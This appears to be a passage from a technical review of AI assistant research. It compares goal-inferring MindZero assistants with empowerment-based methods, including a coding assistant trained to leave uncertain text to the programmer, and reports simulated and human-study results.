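In the gridworld test, a simulated person wanted to bring two coloured blocks together. The two MindZero assistants sped up the task by 23.0 and 24.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup, because their guesses changed so often that the assistant kept turning around and never picked up an object in time. However, the goals in this game are simple, and ten different blocks would allow only 45 pairs.

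The household test is more relevant to scaling because the assistant has to infer which objects the person needs, how many, and where they should go. It also cannot see everything, and the tasks take longer. The best MindZero model achieved a speedup of 19.1 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.3 per cent for the same small model before training.

Considering several possible goals was important. When the researchers limited the model to one guess, its speedup fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent. Without the term that rewards spreading probability, it fell to 5.2 per cent. These results support a central idea of assistance games, that an assistant should take its uncertainty into account and not act only on its best guess.

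Twelve people then did household tasks with the assistants. MindZero made them 19.7 per cent faster than when they worked alone, and Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4 per cent faster. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, but a study this small cannot show that they are equally good.

MindZero trains only the part that infers goals, and an existing planner chooses how to help. This resembles the simpler assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues did not test, which would predict the house and then take an obviously useful action. MindZero's success suggests this design is worth trying in MBAG. The tasks differ too much to show which system is better.

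### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant that increases a person's empowerment, their influence over what happens later, may not need to infer the goal at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* turns this idea into a training method. The assistant practises with a human policy while neural networks learn which future states tend to follow each combination of actions. For a future state g, the assistant's reward approximates

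log [ p(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / p(g | s, aᴿ) ].

This reward compares the chance of reaching g after the human's actual action with the average chance over the actions the human might have taken. If those chances are 0.5 and 0.1, the reward is ln 5, or 1.61. If the human's action makes no difference, the reward is 0. Trained on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learns to create situations in which the human's choices matter.

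The method still needs a person or a human model for the assistant to practise with. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier empowerment research typically used simple environments similar to gridworlds or video games. The paper applies empowerment to a coding assistant that suggests what a programmer might type next.

Their method trains the assistant using only existing programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next three tokens (pieces of text) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.8. The first two have a total probability of 0.855, but adding the third lowers it to 0.43. The assistant learns to write two tokens and stop,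 leaving the uncertain choice to the programmer.

Ellis and colleagues reason that typing predictable text gives a person little influence over the program, so an assistant should type it. Their calculation only approximates empowerment, because it gives a rough upper bound on the influence of the next piece of text and considers one human action at a time.

In a simulated test, a language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. On average, its success rate was 192 per cent higher, or nearly three times as high, with an assistant using the method than with one trained by supervised fine-tuning. A language model also wrote the training programs, so neither the training nor this test involved human programmers.

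Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each participant worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the special training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result with people | Empowerment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
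| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference and the differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Judging from the figures, participants also accepted fewer suggestions in total from the empowerment assistant, about 17 each compared with 21. If accepted suggestions were of average length, it contributed less than half as much text as the other assistant. People apparently liked it because it interrupted them less and made fewer mistakes, rather than because it did more of the work. The main results do not show whether it helped them solve the problems sooner.

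The version people used was also much less cautious than the simulated programmer's. Its threshold corresponded to a probability of about 0.06, compared with about 0.8 in the simulation. The two experiments therefore support the general method more than any particular threshold.

Ellis and colleagues describe this approach as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment stands in for the person's unknown reward. It is attractive when much of a task is predictable and mistakes have serious consequences.

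The study did not compare empowerment with an assistant that infers goals, so it cannot show that goal inference is unnecessary. The MBAG experiments give some reason to think it is needed, because the "pretrained" assistant followed a similar rule and barely reduced the human model's work. Programmers type a lot of predictable text, but an assistant in MBAG had to make less certain guesses about the house before it could help much.
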